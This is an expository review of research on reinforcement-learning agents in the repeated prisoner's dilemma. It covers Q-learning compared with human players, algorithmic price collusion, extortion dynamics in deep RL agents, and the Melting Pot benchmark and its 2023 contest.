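In these games a player gets 12 for cooperating with a defector, 25 for mutual defection and 50 for defecting on a cooperator. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, is 32, 40 or 48. The standard program bases its choice only on the last round, so it distinguishes four situations: both players cooperated, only the program did, only the partner did, or neither did. For each situation it stores one estimate of the value of cooperating and one of the value of defecting, eight in all.

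Each number, written Q(s, a), estimates the total payoff from making move a in situation s and then always choosing the move with the higher estimate. Later rounds count for less, according to the discount factor δ. After every round the program updates the estimate for the move it has just made:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

π is the payoff from the round, s′ is the new situation, and "max" picks the higher of the two estimates stored for that situation. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new information.

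Kasberger and colleagues started every estimate near 6/(1 − δ), which is 60 at δ = 0.9. If the learning rate is 0.15 and both players cooperate, earning 40 points each, the program's estimate for cooperating rises to 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × (40 + 0.9 × 60) = 65.1. If the program defects instead, it earns 50 points and its estimate for defecting rises to 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × (50 + 0.9 × 60) = 66.6. The estimate for defecting ends up 1.5 points higher, which is 15 per cent of the 10-point difference in rewards.

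The value of cooperating can catch up with the value of defecting only through the last term of the rule, which includes the value of the situation that follows. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat. After mutual cooperation, the program can earn 40 in every round, for a discounted total of 400. After defecting on the partner, its best course is to cooperate during the one round of retaliation and keep cooperating afterwards, which is worth 12 + 0.9 × 400 = 372. Cooperating now is therefore worth 40 + 0.9 × 400 = 400, and defecting is worth 50 + 0.9 × 372 = 384.8.

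A program whose eight estimates all start at 60 has no information about this difference. Cooperating loses it 10 points immediately, so at δ = 0.9 it will favour cooperation only when its estimate for the situation after cooperating is more than 11.1 points higher than for the one after defecting (0.9 × 11.1 ≈ 10). At δ = 0.5 the gap would have to exceed 20 points. The program updates only one of its eight estimates per round.

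### Learning from a partner who is also learning

The program sometimes moves at random to find out where each move leads. In the standard version, the chance of a random move starts near 100 per cent, halves about every 1,330 rounds and drops below 5 per cent after about 5,750.

These random moves hide the benefits of cooperation. While the partner moves at random, it cooperates half the time whatever the program does, so cooperating brings no later reward. Cooperating then averages 26 points a round and defecting averages 37.5, so the program and its partner are both right to favour defection in every situation. As random moves become rarer, the partner begins to respond to the last round, but the program's estimates still reflect the partner's earlier random play.

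In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested several Q-learning programs against tit-for-tat and against each other. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but they had more trouble with another learner, whose behaviour kept changing and which had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. Programs did best if they remembered more rounds, stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, and explored for longer.

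Cooperation between two learners is still possible, even if neither remembers the last round and so cannot punish a defection. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, proved this for a simplified case. They set the learning rate to 1, so that each estimate equals the last payoff from that move, and made experiments extremely rare, especially costly ones. With T, R, P and S for the four payoffs as before, two such learners settle on cooperation if

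R − P > 2(P − S)

and on defection if the left side is smaller. The condition reflects how many players have to experiment. To leave mutual defection, both must try cooperating in the same round, and each expects to lose P − S by doing so. To leave mutual cooperation, only one has to try defecting, with an expected loss of R − P.

With payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the two sides are equal. With Kasberger and colleagues' payoffs, the right side is 26 and the left side is at most 23, so learners of this simplified kind would defect at all three rewards. Arthur Dolgopolov has since shown by a different method that, for some payoffs and settings, Q-learning can settle on moves that are not an equilibrium. Whether two Q-learners cooperate therefore depends on details that would not matter to a perfectly rational player.

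### People and programs in twelve games

Kasberger and colleagues combined the three rewards with discount factors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95. For each combination they ran 1,000 simulations, each with two new programs that played only each other. Training ended when neither program had changed its preferred move in any situation for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The researchers then stopped the learning and measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds.

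In the experiments with people, δ was the probability that a supergame continued for another round. The data for eight of the twelve games came from earlier experiments. The other four games combined rewards of 40 and 48 with the two highest values of δ, and the researchers recruited 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam to play them. Each participant played up to 15 supergames and changed partners after each one.

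The table shows how often each group cooperated and the belief threshold for each game. The last column is for programs that explored much more, trying each of their eight options at random about 1,000 times on average instead of 20.

| δ | Reward | Belief threshold | People | Standard programs | Programs with heavy exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 72% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
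| 0.5 | 48 | 38% | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 27% | 60% | 0.35% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 16% | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 22% | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 9% | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 48 | 6% | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 10% | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 5% | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 3% | 88% | 60% | 91% |

Both people and programs generally cooperated more when the reward or the discount factor was higher. They differed most clearly at δ = 0.75 with a reward of 40, where people cooperated in about 60 per cent of rounds and the standard programs almost never did. The programs did not learn to cooperate in that game, even though cooperation is an equilibrium there and is worth trying for anyone who thinks that 27 per cent of partners are conditional cooperators.

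The gap between people and standard programs is statistically significant in eight of the twelve games. The exceptions include a gap of 41 points at δ = 0.9 with a reward of 40, where the results varied widely between simulations. Their standard deviation was 45 points, close to the largest possible for an average of 39 per cent, so most pairs of programs must have cooperated nearly always or hardly ever. This helps explain why such a large gap is not significant, because the test compares ranks and a pair of programs that always cooperated ranks above every group of people.

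Heavy exploration raised the programs' cooperation in games where the reward and discount factor were both very high and lowered it in the others, which widened the differences between games. At δ = 0.95 with rewards of 40 and 48, programs that explored heavily cooperated more than people by a small but statistically significant amount. Those that also remembered two rounds instead of one cooperated 12 to 14 points more than people in those two games, and 11 points more at δ = 0.9 with a reward of 48.

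Sandholm and Crites's advice to explore for longer therefore holds only in the games most favourable to cooperation. Their advice about memory does not always hold either, because remembering two or three rounds raised cooperation in some of the new simulations and lowered it in others.

People still cooperated more overall when the programs' settings were changed. With very optimistic starting estimates, the programs' cooperation at δ = 0.95 with a reward of 48 rose from 60 to 75 per cent, still below the 88 per cent for people. Kasberger and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of learning rate and exploration for each of three memory lengths. For every combination, people's average cooperation rate over the twelve games was between 20 and 50 percentage points higher than the programs'. With some settings, the programs cooperated more than people in a few of the games most favourable to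 cooperation, but no setting achieved this across all twelve.

### What the programs learned to do

The researchers could read each standard program's strategy directly from its eight numbers. They had to estimate people's strategies statistically, by assuming that each person followed one of a list of strategies with occasional mistakes and finding the mixture of strategies that best fit people's choices.

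In the four games with the highest rewards and discount factors, the tit-for-tat and grim-trigger families made up 83 to 95 per cent of people's strategies. This includes lenient versions, which wait for more than one defection before punishing. The lenient versions made up roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the total, although the estimates for individual strategies are imprecise. The programs also learned tit-for-tat, but almost never grim trigger. Many used win-stay-lose-shift, which people did not use in these four games.

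The most surprising strategy was what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the last round. Two programs that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. When the reward for mutual cooperation is 48 points, they average only 36.5 points a round. At that reward, 56 per cent of the standard programs learned this rule at δ = 0.9 and 64 per cent at δ = 0.95. This explains why their cooperation fell from 66 to 60 per cent as the future became more important.

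Such a rule can arise, for example, when δ is 0.9, the reward is 40, and both programs have learned about each other only while moving at random. Their estimates in every situation would then be about 375 for defecting and 363.5 for cooperating. As exploration fades, both defect and get 25 each round, less than they had been getting. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection therefore falls, and in about seven rounds it drops below the estimate for cooperating.

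If only one program tries cooperating, it gets 12, its estimate for cooperating falls to about 361.4, and it soon goes back to defecting. If both try it in the same round, each gets 40 and its estimate rises to about 365.6, so both learn to cooperate after mutual defection. But their estimates still favour defecting after mutual cooperation, so they defect in the next round and begin alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

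The cycle is not an equilibrium, because a program could defect when its partner cooperates, collect 50 instead of the reward and return to the cycle two rounds later. To learn this, it would need a good estimate for the situation after it has exploited its partner. That situation seldom occurs once exploration has faded, and the stored estimate may date from a time when both programs mostly defected. The mistake also loses the program only 2 points per cycle when the reward is 48. At a reward of 40 it loses 10, and at δ = 0.95 only 9 per cent of programs learned the rule.

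When Kasberger and colleagues kept the chance of a random move at 5 per cent or more throughout, win-shift-lose-shift became less common but did not disappear. A much higher chance of random moves made win-stay-lose-shift the most common strategy in the games with high rewards and discount factors. Two programs that follow that strategy cooperate continuously.

This helps explain why heavy exploration did so little for cooperation at a reward of 32. A player who always defects against win-stay-lose-shift alternates between 50 and 25, averaging 37.5, which is less than a reward of 40 or 48 but more than 32. Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay-lose-shift as an equilibrium at δ = 0.95 with a reward of 32, but the payoffs contradict this because a single defection earns 50 and then 25 before cooperation resumes, more than two rounds of 32. The rule therefore could not have sustained cooperation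 among the heavily exploring programs in that game, 92 per cent of which learned to always defect.

### Programs that keep prices high

Economists became interested in Q-learning largely because of pricing. Two firms that sell similar products face a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because both profit from high prices but each can gain customers by undercutting the other. Keeping prices high is cooperation from the firms' point of view, but collusion from their customers'.

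Kasberger and colleagues took their standard settings from Calvano and colleagues (2020), who, like Klein (2021), let Q-learning programs set prices in simulated markets. The programs often learned to charge collusive prices without being told to. If one of them cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually rose again, much as they would if the programs were punishing the cut and then forgiving it. Werner (2022) compared such programs with people in a laboratory market and found that the programs can collude more than people do.

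These results show that two Q-learners can sustain cooperation in games with many more moves than the prisoner's dilemma. They also fit the upper end of the range in the twelve games, because pricing simulations typically use a discount factor of 0.95 or more.

But this kind of cooperation depends partly on the programs not learning about the options they didn't choose. Asker and colleagues (2024) compared standard Q-learning, which updates only the estimate for the chosen price, with a version that also updates the estimates for the other prices. With the second version, prices quickly fell to the level of a single-round equilibrium. Boczoń and colleagues (2024) also found less cooperation with this version in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It has the same problem as regret, because it evaluates defection against the move the partner actually made. Standard Q-learning doesn't make this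 comparison, so it can remain in a cooperative pattern.

Pricing software is already in commercial use. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, cites studies of its effects on Amazon Marketplace, in German petrol retailing and in the market for allergy medicines. Two sellers that meet in the same market every day resemble the fixed pairs in the simulations, but a program that deals with a succession of partners does not.

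### Changing partners

People in the laboratory met a new partner in every supergame, while each program trained with a single partner in one unbroken game. Kasberger and colleagues changed the programs' training in two steps to find out how much this difference mattered.

First they kept the pairs together but divided play into supergames that ended at random, as in the experiments with people. They also gave the programs separate estimates for the opening round, which now came up every 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Cooperation stayed close to its earlier level, and win-shift-lose-shift and win-stay-lose-shift still produced most of it.

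Next they put the programs in groups of ten and drew new pairs at random after every supergame, as they had with people. Cooperation collapsed, staying below 10 per cent in every game except the two with δ = 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48. At δ = 0.9 with a reward of 48, people matched this way had cooperated in 89 per cent of rounds.

| Training | Cooperation among programs | Main cooperative strategies |
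|---|---|---|
| One partner, one unbroken game | Up to 66% | Win-shift-lose-shift, win-stay-lose-shift |
| One partner, many supergames | Similar | Win-shift-lose-shift, win-stay-lose-shift |
| Ten programs, new partner each supergame | Below 10%, except in two games | Grim trigger |

Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared in the groups of ten, and win-stay-lose-shift mostly did too. Where the programs still cooperated, they mostly used grim trigger. They still differed from people, who use a good deal of tit-for-tat as well as grim trigger.

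The payoffs may explain why the strategies changed. Against a partner who always defects, win-shift-lose-shift and win-stay-lose-shift both cooperate every second round and average 18.5 points, while grim trigger is exploited only in the first round and gets 25 points in every later round. Two programs with fixed partners can settle into a shared pattern without ever meeting a player who would exploit it. In a group of ten, a strategy has to do reasonably well against all the other players' strategies, including constant defection.

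The fall in cooperation probably has to do with how the programs gather information. At δ = 0.9 with a reward of 48, the belief threshold is 6 per cent, so a single conditional cooperator among a program's nine possible partners would be enough to justify opening with cooperation. But a Q-learner updates its estimate for opening with cooperation only when it opens that way. If it meets a few defectors in a row, that estimate drops below the one for defecting, and the program stops opening with cooperation except through random moves, which become rarer over time. It may then never detect a conditional cooperator among the other nine. Two programs that happen to start cooperating together meet again in the next round if they are in a fixed pair, but in the group each probably meets a defector next.

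Larger groups take longer to settle because all ten programs have to stop changing, and the researchers acknowledge that the longer training may explain some of the difference. They report results only for the standard level of exploration, and heavier exploration might have preserved more cooperation. They call the method stranger matching, but all ten programs use the same algorithm and settings, and each meets the other nine many times during training. Cooperation still collapsed, so it is doubtful that programs trained this way would do better with completely new partners.

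### Unequal experience

The comparison is uneven because the programs had far more experience of the game itself than the people in the laboratory. The programs had normally played at least 100 million rounds before the researchers measured anything. The 240 new participants made 43,950 choices, or about 183 each, and the averages include choices they made while they were still learning.

In the four games with new participants, people cooperated in 68 to 73 per cent of rounds in their first supergame, more than the fully trained standard programs did in each game. By their last supergame, people had reached 86 to 99 per cent. Programs with heavy exploration exceeded people's overall average in two games, reaching 85 and 91 per cent, but people reached 93 per cent in both games in their last supergame. Only the programs with a longer memory still cooperated more than people did by then.

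People, however, had learned a great deal before they arrived in the laboratory, as Kasberger and colleagues point out, and they seem to have less left to learn there. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, simulated players whose experience changes only their first move in each supergame. After that, their moves depend only on what happened in the previous round. This model predicted people's cooperation in new data at least as well as more complicated ones. A person who already has a workable way of responding to partners needs to learn only whether the strangers in the room are worth trusting, whereas a Q-learner has to learn the responses as well.

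Some of the human advantage may not come from learning. People cooperated in 8 per cent of rounds at δ = 0.5 with a reward of 32, where cooperation is not an equilibrium, and some of them may have cared about their partner's earnings. A Q-learner's update rule uses only its own payoff, so the program had no reason to cooperate in that game, and defecting was a good choice by that measure.

The study also never paired a program with a person, the pairing that matters most for unfamiliar partners. Blonski and colleagues' optimiser did play with people, and it opened with cooperation at δ = 0.85. But like the learners that Sandholm and Crites paired with tit-for-tat, it trained with a partner that already responded to cooperation and did not change while it learned.

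## Agents trained in advance against many kinds of partner

Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learning programs trained only with copies of themselves, and those that kept changing partners rarely cooperated. Another approach is to train an agent beforehand against many different partners, so it can work out during a game what kind of partner it has. Most of this research uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the moves.

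### Why agents trained only with each other defect

The main experiment of this kind is in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2.

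Defecting therefore earns a player 1 point more than cooperating in the current round, whatever the partner does. Cooperating is better only if it makes the partner cooperate more later. The partner's cooperation is worth 2 points, so for a player who looks one round ahead, cooperating now has to raise the chance that the partner cooperates next round by more than 50 percentage points.

An untrained network does not respond to its partner in this way. Like a Q-learning program that is still exploring, it moves more or less at random, so the other agent learns only that defecting earns an extra point. Once both defect more often, an agent that happened to start returning cooperation would gain almost nothing, because its partner would rarely cooperate. A larger network does not remove this difficulty, because each agent would still lack a partner that responds to its moves.

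Weis and colleagues attribute this to two problems. Repeated games have many equilibria, some of them poor, and each agent's environment changes as its partner learns.

### Earlier methods and their assumptions

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied such agents in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table, and treated the other agent as part of the environment. In one game, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other player. They learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. An agent that treats its partner as part of a fixed environment cannot account for how its own behaviour affects what the partner learns.

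In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) designed a method that does account for the partner's learning. It calculates how the partner's next learning step depends on the agent's current strategy, then adjusts that strategy partly to steer the step. Two agents that used the method learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the method assumes that the partner learns by taking small steps towards a higher payoff for itself. Weis and colleagues point out that this assumption becomes inconsistent if both agents use the method, because each then treats the other as a simpler learner than it is.

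In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), Lerer and Peysakhovich instead built a conditional cooperator from two policies trained in self-play, one that cooperates and one that defects. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and switches to the defecting one for a while if its partner has gained too much by defecting. This extends tit-for-tat to games in which cooperating takes a long series of moves. The agent does not need to know how its partner learns, but it assumes that the partner cooperates in roughly the way that emerged in self-play, so it might punish a stranger who tries to cooperate in a different way.

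### A mixed pool of partners

Weis and colleagues wanted agents to learn about their partners without a built-in assumption of this kind. They trained each agent in games of 100 rounds. The partner was another learning agent in half of these games and a randomly drawn, simple fixed strategy in the other half. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to judge from the moves.

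Each fixed strategy consists of five probabilities: the chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew each probability uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Always defect, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift have every probability at 0 or 1. Random draws are rarely close to these strategies, and only about one in 10,000 comes within 0.1 of tit-for-tat on all four responses.

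Most of the fixed strategies do not reward cooperation. After both players cooperate, a player who looks one round ahead gains by cooperating again only if this raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points, which is true for one in eight of the strategies drawn. The learning agents are therefore unlikely to have become cooperative just by meeting cooperative partners.

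The agents use a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward so that each move can depend on all the earlier rounds of the game. The network's weights change only between games, so any adjustment to a partner within the 100 rounds is in-context adaptation.

The researchers tried two ways of training these networks. Advantage actor-critic, or A2C, is a standard method that makes a move more likely if it led to better results than the network expected. The other, which they introduced and call predictive policy improvement, or PPI, trains a network to predict the moves and rewards in a game. The agent then uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead after each possible move and estimate how many points that move will bring. It chooses move a with a probability proportional to

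p(a) × exp(β Q(a))

where p(a) is the probability that the network itself predicts for the move, Q(a) is the estimated value and β sets how strongly the estimate counts. Weis and colleagues set β to 0.01, so an advantage of 10 points raises the odds of a move by only about a tenth. They then retrained the network on the new games, which made it predict the slightly better choices, and repeated the process for 30 phases. The PPI network also had a head start, because it first learned from 200,000 games between randomly drawn fixed strategies.

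### How extortion could lead to cooperation

Agents trained by either method ended up cooperating with the other learning agents. Weis and colleagues propose an explanation that depends on extortion, which in a repeated game means making it worthwhile for the partner to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the gains. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012.

Suppose an extorter always defects after its partner defects, but cooperates only 80 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 point and has an 80 per cent chance of getting 2 back, for an average gain of 0.6. The extorter receives 2 points and has an 80 per cent chance of giving up 1, for an average gain of 1.2. The partner does best by cooperating in every round, even though the extorter gains twice as much.

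The ability to adapt to unfamiliar partners makes an agent easier to extort. An agent trained to find the best reply to each new partner will learn that the best reply to an extorter is to give in, whereas an extorter gains nothing from a partner that always defects.

Two extorters, however, do badly together. If both start by cooperating and each returns cooperation 80 per cent of the time, cooperation soon dies out, and each earns about 5 points over 100 rounds instead of 100. If one raises its rate to 90 per cent, it earns about 6.1 points and the other about 7.1. In this simplified model, a player earns more by being more generous as long as its partner returns cooperation more than half the time. If both do so, each has a reason to keep raising its rate until they are playing tit-for-tat. Below one half, a player earns more by being less generous, so mutual defection remains a possible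 outcome.

The trained networks can follow much more complicated strategies than these, so Weis and colleagues tested the steps of their explanation separately. They first trained a PPI agent against fixed strategies only. It learned to recognise a partner's strategy during the game and quickly settle on the best reply. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative within each game and from one game to the next.

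This builds on earlier work by Meulemans and colleagues, who found a similar path to cooperation but needed two kinds of agent. One learned quickly and simply, while the other learned slowly and took account of how its partners learned. In the mixed pool, every agent fills both roles. It adapts quickly within a game, which lets others extort it, and it learns to extort others through slow changes to its weights over many games.

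### Removing parts of the training

Weis and colleagues also ran two versions of the training in which they expected cooperation to fail. In one, they told each agent at the start of a game whether it faced a learning agent or a fixed strategy, and gave it the probabilities that defined the fixed strategy. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so the agents trained only with each other. Both versions ended in mutual defection.

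| Test | PPI | A2C |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pool, no labels | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| Mixed pool, partner identified | Defection | Defection |
| Learning agents only | Defection | Defection |
| New agent against a frozen, adaptive one | Earned about 0.9 a round | Earned about 1.25 a round |
| Two extorters trained together | Cooperation | Cooperation at first, then defection in some runs |

The first version is more informative because the agents met the same mixture of partners and still defected, so variety alone is not enough to produce cooperation. This is probably because an agent that knows it is facing another learner can treat that case separately. It does not need to apply the adaptive habits it learned against fixed strategies, so the two learners play as they would have without the pool.

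The second version's result is less clear for PPI. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from its training, they also replaced the 200,000 preliminary games with random moves, so either change could have caused the defection. With A2C, they removed only the fixed strategies.

The evidence for extortion is stronger for PPI than for A2C. The A2C agent that earned 1.25 points a round did exploit its partner, since the payoffs imply that the partner averaged at most 0.5. But its behaviour was irregular, and the researchers suspect that it had found a complicated way of exploiting that particular opponent. When two A2C extorters trained together, some runs returned to defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The staged tests show that each step can occur, so the explanation is plausible, but they don't prove that the same steps produced cooperation in the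 mixed pool. Some direct evidence comes from early in the mixed training, when agents of both types tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then cooperated more.

These results also depend on agents not fully exploiting the fixed length of the game. In theory, players who know that there are exactly 100 rounds should defect throughout. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough for networks this small to behave as if the game had no end. Apart from its last few rounds, the game strongly favours cooperation. In the comparison between grim trigger and always defect, opening with cooperation risks 1 point against a defector and gains 98 against a conditional cooperator, so an agent should cooperate if it believes there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that its partner is a conditional cooperator. Strikingly, agents trained only with each other still defected, but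 in harder games agents trained with the mixed pool might defect too.

### How unfamiliar the partners were

The mixed pool produced cooperation between learning agents that had played each other throughout their training. The agents had no labels, but by the end each had learned to deal with agents like its current partner, so the partners were effectively familiar. A stronger test of cooperation with unfamiliar partners would pair agents from separate training runs, because they might have learned different ways of opening a game or forgiving a defection. Weis and colleagues do not report such a test.

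The agents adapted to individual fixed strategies that they had probably never met in exactly that form, so they could deal with new partners, but only within narrow limits. Each strategy depended only on the previous round and never changed during a game, and the agents' training covered the whole range of such strategies. The best reply to most of them was also to exploit them rather than cooperate.

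In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used evolutionary and similar search methods to train strategies against more than 170 known opponents, including many classic ones. The trained strategies then won tournaments against the same opponents. They were also among the best when players sometimes made the wrong move by accident, although one human-designed strategy did comparably well.

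Those victories show how much a strategy can gain if its designers know which opponents it will face. A player that has practised against every opponent can learn which openings identify each strategy and how far it can exploit that strategy. A new opponent might respond differently to the same opening. S++ had a weaker form of this advantage, because its designer knew many of the algorithms it would face but did not train it on them.

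### Testing agents with new partners

Melting Pot, a set of tests created at DeepMind, evaluates agents with partners they did not train with. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* because agents can do well in training yet be unable to deal with other partners.

Researchers can train their agents for as long as they like in a game's physical setting, which includes the map, objects and rules. But they cannot train the agents with the test partners, a separate group of programs called the background population. The agents' weights don't change during the test, so the agents can respond to new partners only through what they remember of the current game.

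Most tests mix trained agents with strangers. In resident mode, a few strangers join a majority of trained agents. In visitor mode, one or a few trained agents join a larger group of strangers. The main score is the average reward of the trained agents. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of a single trained agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved the same way.

| | Partners in training | Partners in the test |
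|---|---|---|
| **Harper and colleagues** | More than 170 known strategies | The same strategies |
| **Weis and colleagues** | Random fixed strategies and other learning agents | New draws of the same kind and the same learning agents |
| **Melting Pot** | Usually agents trained together | Strangers, often mixed with familiar agents |

In the 2021 version of the prisoner's dilemma, eight players move around a map and collect green objects, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player fires a beam at another, the objects they have each collected determine their moves. A player with three green objects and one red one, for example, counts as cooperating with 75 per cent probability. The payoffs are 0, 1, 3 and 4. Players can see part of the map and recognise each other by colour, so they can watch what others collect and choose whom to approach.

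Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of deep reinforcement learner, each in a selfish version that maximised its own reward and a "prosocial" version that maximised the group's. The table gives the results for one of these, A3C, which is closely related to A2C. The last column shows the score of an agent that trained on the test itself, as a rough guide to how high a score was possible.

| Situation | Selfish A3C | Prosocial A3C | Trained on the test |
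|---|---|---|---|
| Eight agents that trained together | 7.1 | 20.0 | |
| One agent joins seven constant cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 | 55.7 |
| Six agents, joined by two constant cooperators | 10.7 | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Six agents, joined by two constant defectors | 7.4 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| One agent joins seven bots that retaliate after one defection | 32.9 | 9.1 | 36.8 |
| One agent joins seven bots that retaliate after two defections | 52.3 | 8.7 | 60.8 |

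With familiar partners, the prosocial agents earned almost three times as much reward as the selfish ones. Reward does not directly measure how often agents cooperated, but the difference is close to the 3 to 1 ratio between the rewards for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. We would expect this if selfish agents that trained together had learned to defect.

The prosocial agents' advantage mostly disappeared when they met strangers. They earned less than the selfish agents in five of the six tests with new partners, and the same was true for the other two kinds of learner. Two defectors in a group of eight reduced the prosocial A3C agents' average from 20.0 to 6.3. Leibo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a stag hunt, and explained that agents trained only among cooperators had not learned to protect themselves.

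The last two rows are more surprising. There, the bots cooperate until someone defects on them and then defect for the rest of the game. Leibo and colleagues expected agents to do best by cooperating until near the end. But against the more forgiving bots, the selfish agents, which had apparently learned to defect, earned six times as much as the prosocial ones.

The rules are a likely explanation. After an encounter, the player with the lower payoff lost the objects it had collected and sat out 200 of the game's 1,000 steps. The winner kept its objects and could go straight to another partner, so exploiting a cooperator brought more than the extra point in the payoff table. With seven bots in the game, a visitor could also exploit several of them before retaliation spread. In a repeated game between two players, by contrast, a defector has to face the same partner in the next round.

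### A change of rules and a change of ranking

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) changed these rules so that after every encounter, both players left the game for the same short time and returned with a fresh stock of objects. It also raised the temptation payoff from 4 to 5 and expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 tests. This time, prosocial agents did best in the prisoner's dilemma, although selfish agents still did better overall.

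The new rules probably helped cooperators, because they no longer had to leave the game while the player who had exploited them stayed. The rules may not explain the whole change, since Agapiou and colleagues also altered the test partners and the training. But the reversal shows that how agents rank at dealing with strangers can depend heavily on details of the game.

The new version also includes a two-player prisoner's dilemma, which is much closer to the games in the rest of the research. Trained agents usually meet the same partner more than 50 times. The partners in the ten tests include some that always cooperate, some that always defect, and others that play grim trigger or tit-for-tat. One partner plays tit-for-tat but sometimes defects without provocation, so an agent has to forgive it to avoid a long run of retaliation. Another starts by defecting and changes to tit-for-tat only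 if the agent punishes it.

These tests require the flexibility that Crandall and colleagues wanted from S++. An agent does badly if it always cooperates with a partner that needs punishment, or if it loses a partner's cooperation by never forgiving mistakes. Agapiou and colleagues found that most of the agents they tried had much room to improve across Melting Pot as a whole. They presented these results as a rough guide to standard methods, because they had not tuned each method carefully.

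They also warn that some scores make agents' behaviour look better than it is. Melting Pot usually places scores on a scale from 0, often the score for random moves, to 1, often the score of an agent trained on the test. In Coins, a game based on Lerer and Peysakhovich's, random moves earn so little that every trained agent appears successful. When the researchers watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

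### What contestants submitted

A public contest in 2023 gave other researchers a chance to do better and attracted more than 600 participants (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). Each team submitted agents for four games, including the eight-player prisoner's dilemma. Teams could practise on 22 published tests, but the final ranking depended on 51 tests with partners they had not been able to examine.

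Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best standard agent from Melting Pot 2.0. *Beyond the high score* (2025), a later analysis of the contest, explains that a score above 1 means only that a team beat the best standard agent, not that it solved the tests. Some of the successful teams used reinforcement learning, while others wrote rules by hand.

The overall ranking combines four games, one of which is the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers estimated the ability of eight submissions at each game, and the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* reports that all eight had low ability at the prisoner's dilemma. Marlshmallows, one of the top six teams, used a fixed rule that collected the red objects, which represent defection, whenever it could see any, and then approached the nearest available player. The rule took no account of who that player was or what they had done before.

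Another leading team, called rookie, wanted its agents to cooperate with each other but much less with strangers. It found teammates and strangers hard to tell apart, and concluded that bots that forgave one or more defections encouraged defecting. The team therefore assigned each agent to cooperate or defect at the start, and prevented the defectors from initiating encounters so they would not exploit their teammates.

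In a different game, about dividing territory, Marlshmallows used a signal to distinguish the groups. Its agents began with a fixed sequence of movements, then attacked and took territory from any neighbour that did not perform it. Such a signal works well for the team, but it makes cooperation depend on having the same designer and so excludes unfamiliar partners.

The scoring allowed this because it counted only the rewards of a team's own agents. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote the welfare of the group, but an agent could raise its score by taking points from strangers. In the appendix, they compare what the two sides earned and conclude that future evaluations should also consider other measures.

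Teams could partly predict the unfamiliar partners, because the organisers drew the final tests from the same general types as the published ones, changing details such as the number of strangers and how they responded. Teams knew, for instance, that they would probably meet bots that retaliated after one, two or three defections. This is harder than facing the same opponents again, as in Harper and colleagues' tournaments, but easier than meeting partners the teams know nothing about.

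### People, messages and other partners

Neither Weis and colleagues nor Leibo and colleagues tested their agents with people. Leibo and colleagues had people in mind, and give the example of self-driving cars that must share the road with human drivers, but the strangers in their Melting Pot tests are programs. Most were trained by reinforcement learning, and some combine several trained behaviours according to simple written rules.

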